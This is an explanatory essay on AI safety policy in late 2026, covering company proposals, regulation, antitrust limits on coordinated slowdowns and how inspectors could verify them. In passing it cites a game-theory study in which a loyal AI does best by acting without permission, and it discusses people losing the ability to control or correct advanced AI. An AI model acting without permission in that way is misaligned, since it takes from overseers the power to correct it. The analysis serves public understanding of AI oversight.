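In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

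Employees who leave can speak more freely, and they stop lending their skill and reputation to work they consider dangerous. Those who stay keep access to information that outsiders lack, and may fear that someone less careful would replace them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed even though he puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He considers current models low-risk.

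The argument about replacement is hard to test because nobody can see what a successor would have done differently. Any employee of any company could also make it at any time, so it could justify almost anything. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders proposes deciding by principles that would hold up even if one's predictions were wrong. He notes that people had plausible arguments about consequences both for joining the Manhattan Project and for using its bombs on Japan. An employee could apply this by writing down in advance which events would make her leave, before pay, friends and pride in her work affect her judgement.

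Amodei's account of recruitment partly supports both sides. If companies change their practices to attract people, staff who resign and give a specific reason should also push them to change. But this pressure depends on there being a better employer to go to, and Coxon complained that neither leading company is one.

There is also some evidence that staff who stay can influence decisions. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites earlier reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. He called the delay a precaution, so it is unclear how much of it was due to staff pressure. The resignations drew much public attention to the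 risks of AI but had not led to a federal law by early December.

### What the companies asked for on November 30

On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, leaders of the largest AI companies called for limits on their own industry within hours of one another. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

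1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
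4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would give someone other than the company the power to act on what evaluators find. It would also apply to models that the company uses only internally. The incidents of 2026 involved models that were being tested, so a rule limited to public releases would not have covered them.

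For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help develop its successors. VandeHei and Allen put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. Even if AI could develop a new model instantly, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to about 26. The longer period would also give evaluators time to work, since METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much capability can increase from one generation to the next, which is one reason to have the fifth principle as well.

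Amodei considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. In the race model, too, one careful team hardly lowered the risk.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen quote their warning that, even if AI is perfectly aligned, meaning that it wants what people want it to want, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game, a perfectly loyal AI did best by acting without permission half the time, which illustrates on a small scale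 how this could happen. People could benefit from such a system and still be unable to correct it if they changed their minds or had made a mistake about its goals.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a mechanism in which companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing the next one. The thresholds could loosen as safety methods improve. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

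OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A better model would give the right words higher probabilities and score closer to 1. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute. But 10,000 copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, so a limit on perplexity would not address the resource gap. It also doesn't measure whether people can follow a model's reasoning, which OpenAI wants the first threshold to protect.

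The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has recent experience of acting alone. It says that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after a security failure, "at a real competitive cost".

### The objection that rules favour giants

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a poor reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many small firms that customise models cannot.

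Fixed costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A basic outside audit at $500,000 would take 25% of the revenue of a firm with $2 million in sales, but 0.005% for a firm with $10 billion. A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting small firms. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, and a firm that can pay for the computing power to train one can also pay for an audit. A freelancer who adjusts an existing model to read a bakery's invoices would be exempt.

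VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply from safety advocates, who have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. This weakens the first reply, because if small models are dangerous, exempting them leaves part of the danger in place, but covering them makes Sacks right about the cost. A test based on a model's abilities rather than the company's size might handle the few dangerous small models, but somebody would have to run it on a very large number of small models.

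The fifth principle's limit on how fast the whole industry advances could protect whichever companies are ahead when it takes effect, even against well-funded challengers, and exemptions wouldn't prevent that either. A rule could instead require safeguards only above a fixed level of capability, so that companies below it could catch up at full speed. OpenAI's thresholds would work this way. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to have legislators and independent experts write the details, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

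### What binds developers at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the broadest American commitment, on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the accord calls for. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

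The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The four layers resemble good practice in other industries. But every layer reports to the company, so if the board decides to release a model against its auditor's advice, the accord gives nobody the power to stop it.

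SB 53 imposes legal duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which partly addresses Sacks's objection. These companies must publish a safety plan, follow it, and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

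New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and made the law similar to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ultimately have the model restricted or withdrawn.

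| | Who checks | What they can see | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whatever the company agrees to show the auditor | None outside the company |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Safety plans, incident reports, risk summaries | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
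| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety plans and incident reports | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Documents and, on request, the model itself | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

Even the European rules don't require approval before a release, so the AI Office may learn of a fault only after customers have the model. The rules also focus on models that companies place on the European market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research. The two state laws rely mostly on what companies disclose. Amodei wrote earlier in 2026 that transparency rules of this kind "are not enough", though they had seemed all that was possible at the time.

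Congress could increase or reduce developers' legal duties. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators wanted to replace state laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That exchange would be good for safety only if the federal power survived the negotiations. Otherwise, developers might end up with fewer duties than they have now. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised a comprehensive law. One expert told Stanton that Trump would veto it, while another thought Republicans might cooperate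 after seeing the consequences of inaction.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If no law required AI companies to delay better models, they could try to agree among themselves to do so. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. For example, two flour mills can't agree to produce less in order to raise the price of flour. A court could see an agreement to delay better AI models in much the same way, even if the companies' motive was safety.

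The antitrust risk affects what companies say. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its November article *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

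Altman is right about much of the work. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait, and companies can generally share research on safety methods. The legal risk arises when one company's delay depends on another's promise, which is the kind of agreement that would change the outcome in the race model. A waiver would reduce that risk, but companies might also use it as cover to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. A law that sets the same pace for everyone avoids both problems because companies wouldn't need to make agreements with each other.

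### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A promise to slow down is of little use if a rival can break it secretly. If the five teams in the race model, again with μ = 2 and e = 1, all promise full safety, each expects a payoff of 0.20, compared with 0.08 in the unrestrained race. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.7 would win 35% of the time, which would raise its expected payoff to about 0.245 (0.7 × 0.35).

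If inspectors could exclude cheaters from the race, catching about one in five would be enough to make cheating not worthwhile. If the penalty were only a tenth of a cheater's winnings, cheating would be worthwhile even if inspectors caught everyone, because a cheater would still keep about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.245). Moderately good inspection with a severe penalty can therefore deter cheating better than perfect inspection with a small one.

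The evidence inspectors need depends on what the company promised. If it agreed not to train a larger model, it has to account for its computing power. Suppose its chips can do 100 units of work a month, a new frontier model needs 300, and inspectors can't explain eight units a month. Over a six-month pause, the company could secretly complete 48 units, or 16% of the training run, and at that rate the whole run would take more than three years. Inspectors therefore don't have to account for every chip, as long as the unexplained work is small compared with a frontier run. The calculation fails if the company can alter the records, rent chips elsewhere under another name, or find a training method that needs far less computing power.

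A waiting period is harder to check, because a researcher can ask a new model for advice in a few minutes, whereas training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors would need records of who used the model and for what, and someone inside the company who could recognise research presented as testing. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this. To check a limit based on perplexity, an evaluator could run the model on text that the company has never seen. She would still have to establish that the company has no better model elsewhere, which again requires records of its computing power.

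Instead of inspecting one another, rival companies could each open their records to the same independent body, which would tell the others only whether the company had kept its promise. This would protect trade secrets and reduce the antitrust risk of competitors exchanging sensitive information. The companies would also learn less about who is ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that raises the risk. They could still see whether everyone was keeping to an agreed pace. As with any auditor, the companies should not be able to edit the body's findings or cut off its funding.

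Such a body would have no access to developers in countries that hadn't joined. For China, Amodei proposes limiting exports of chips and chip-making equipment, banning remote access to data centres, protecting models better against theft, and holding talks on safety. Export limits could slow Chinese developers without their consent, but wouldn't reveal what those developers were training on the chips they already had.
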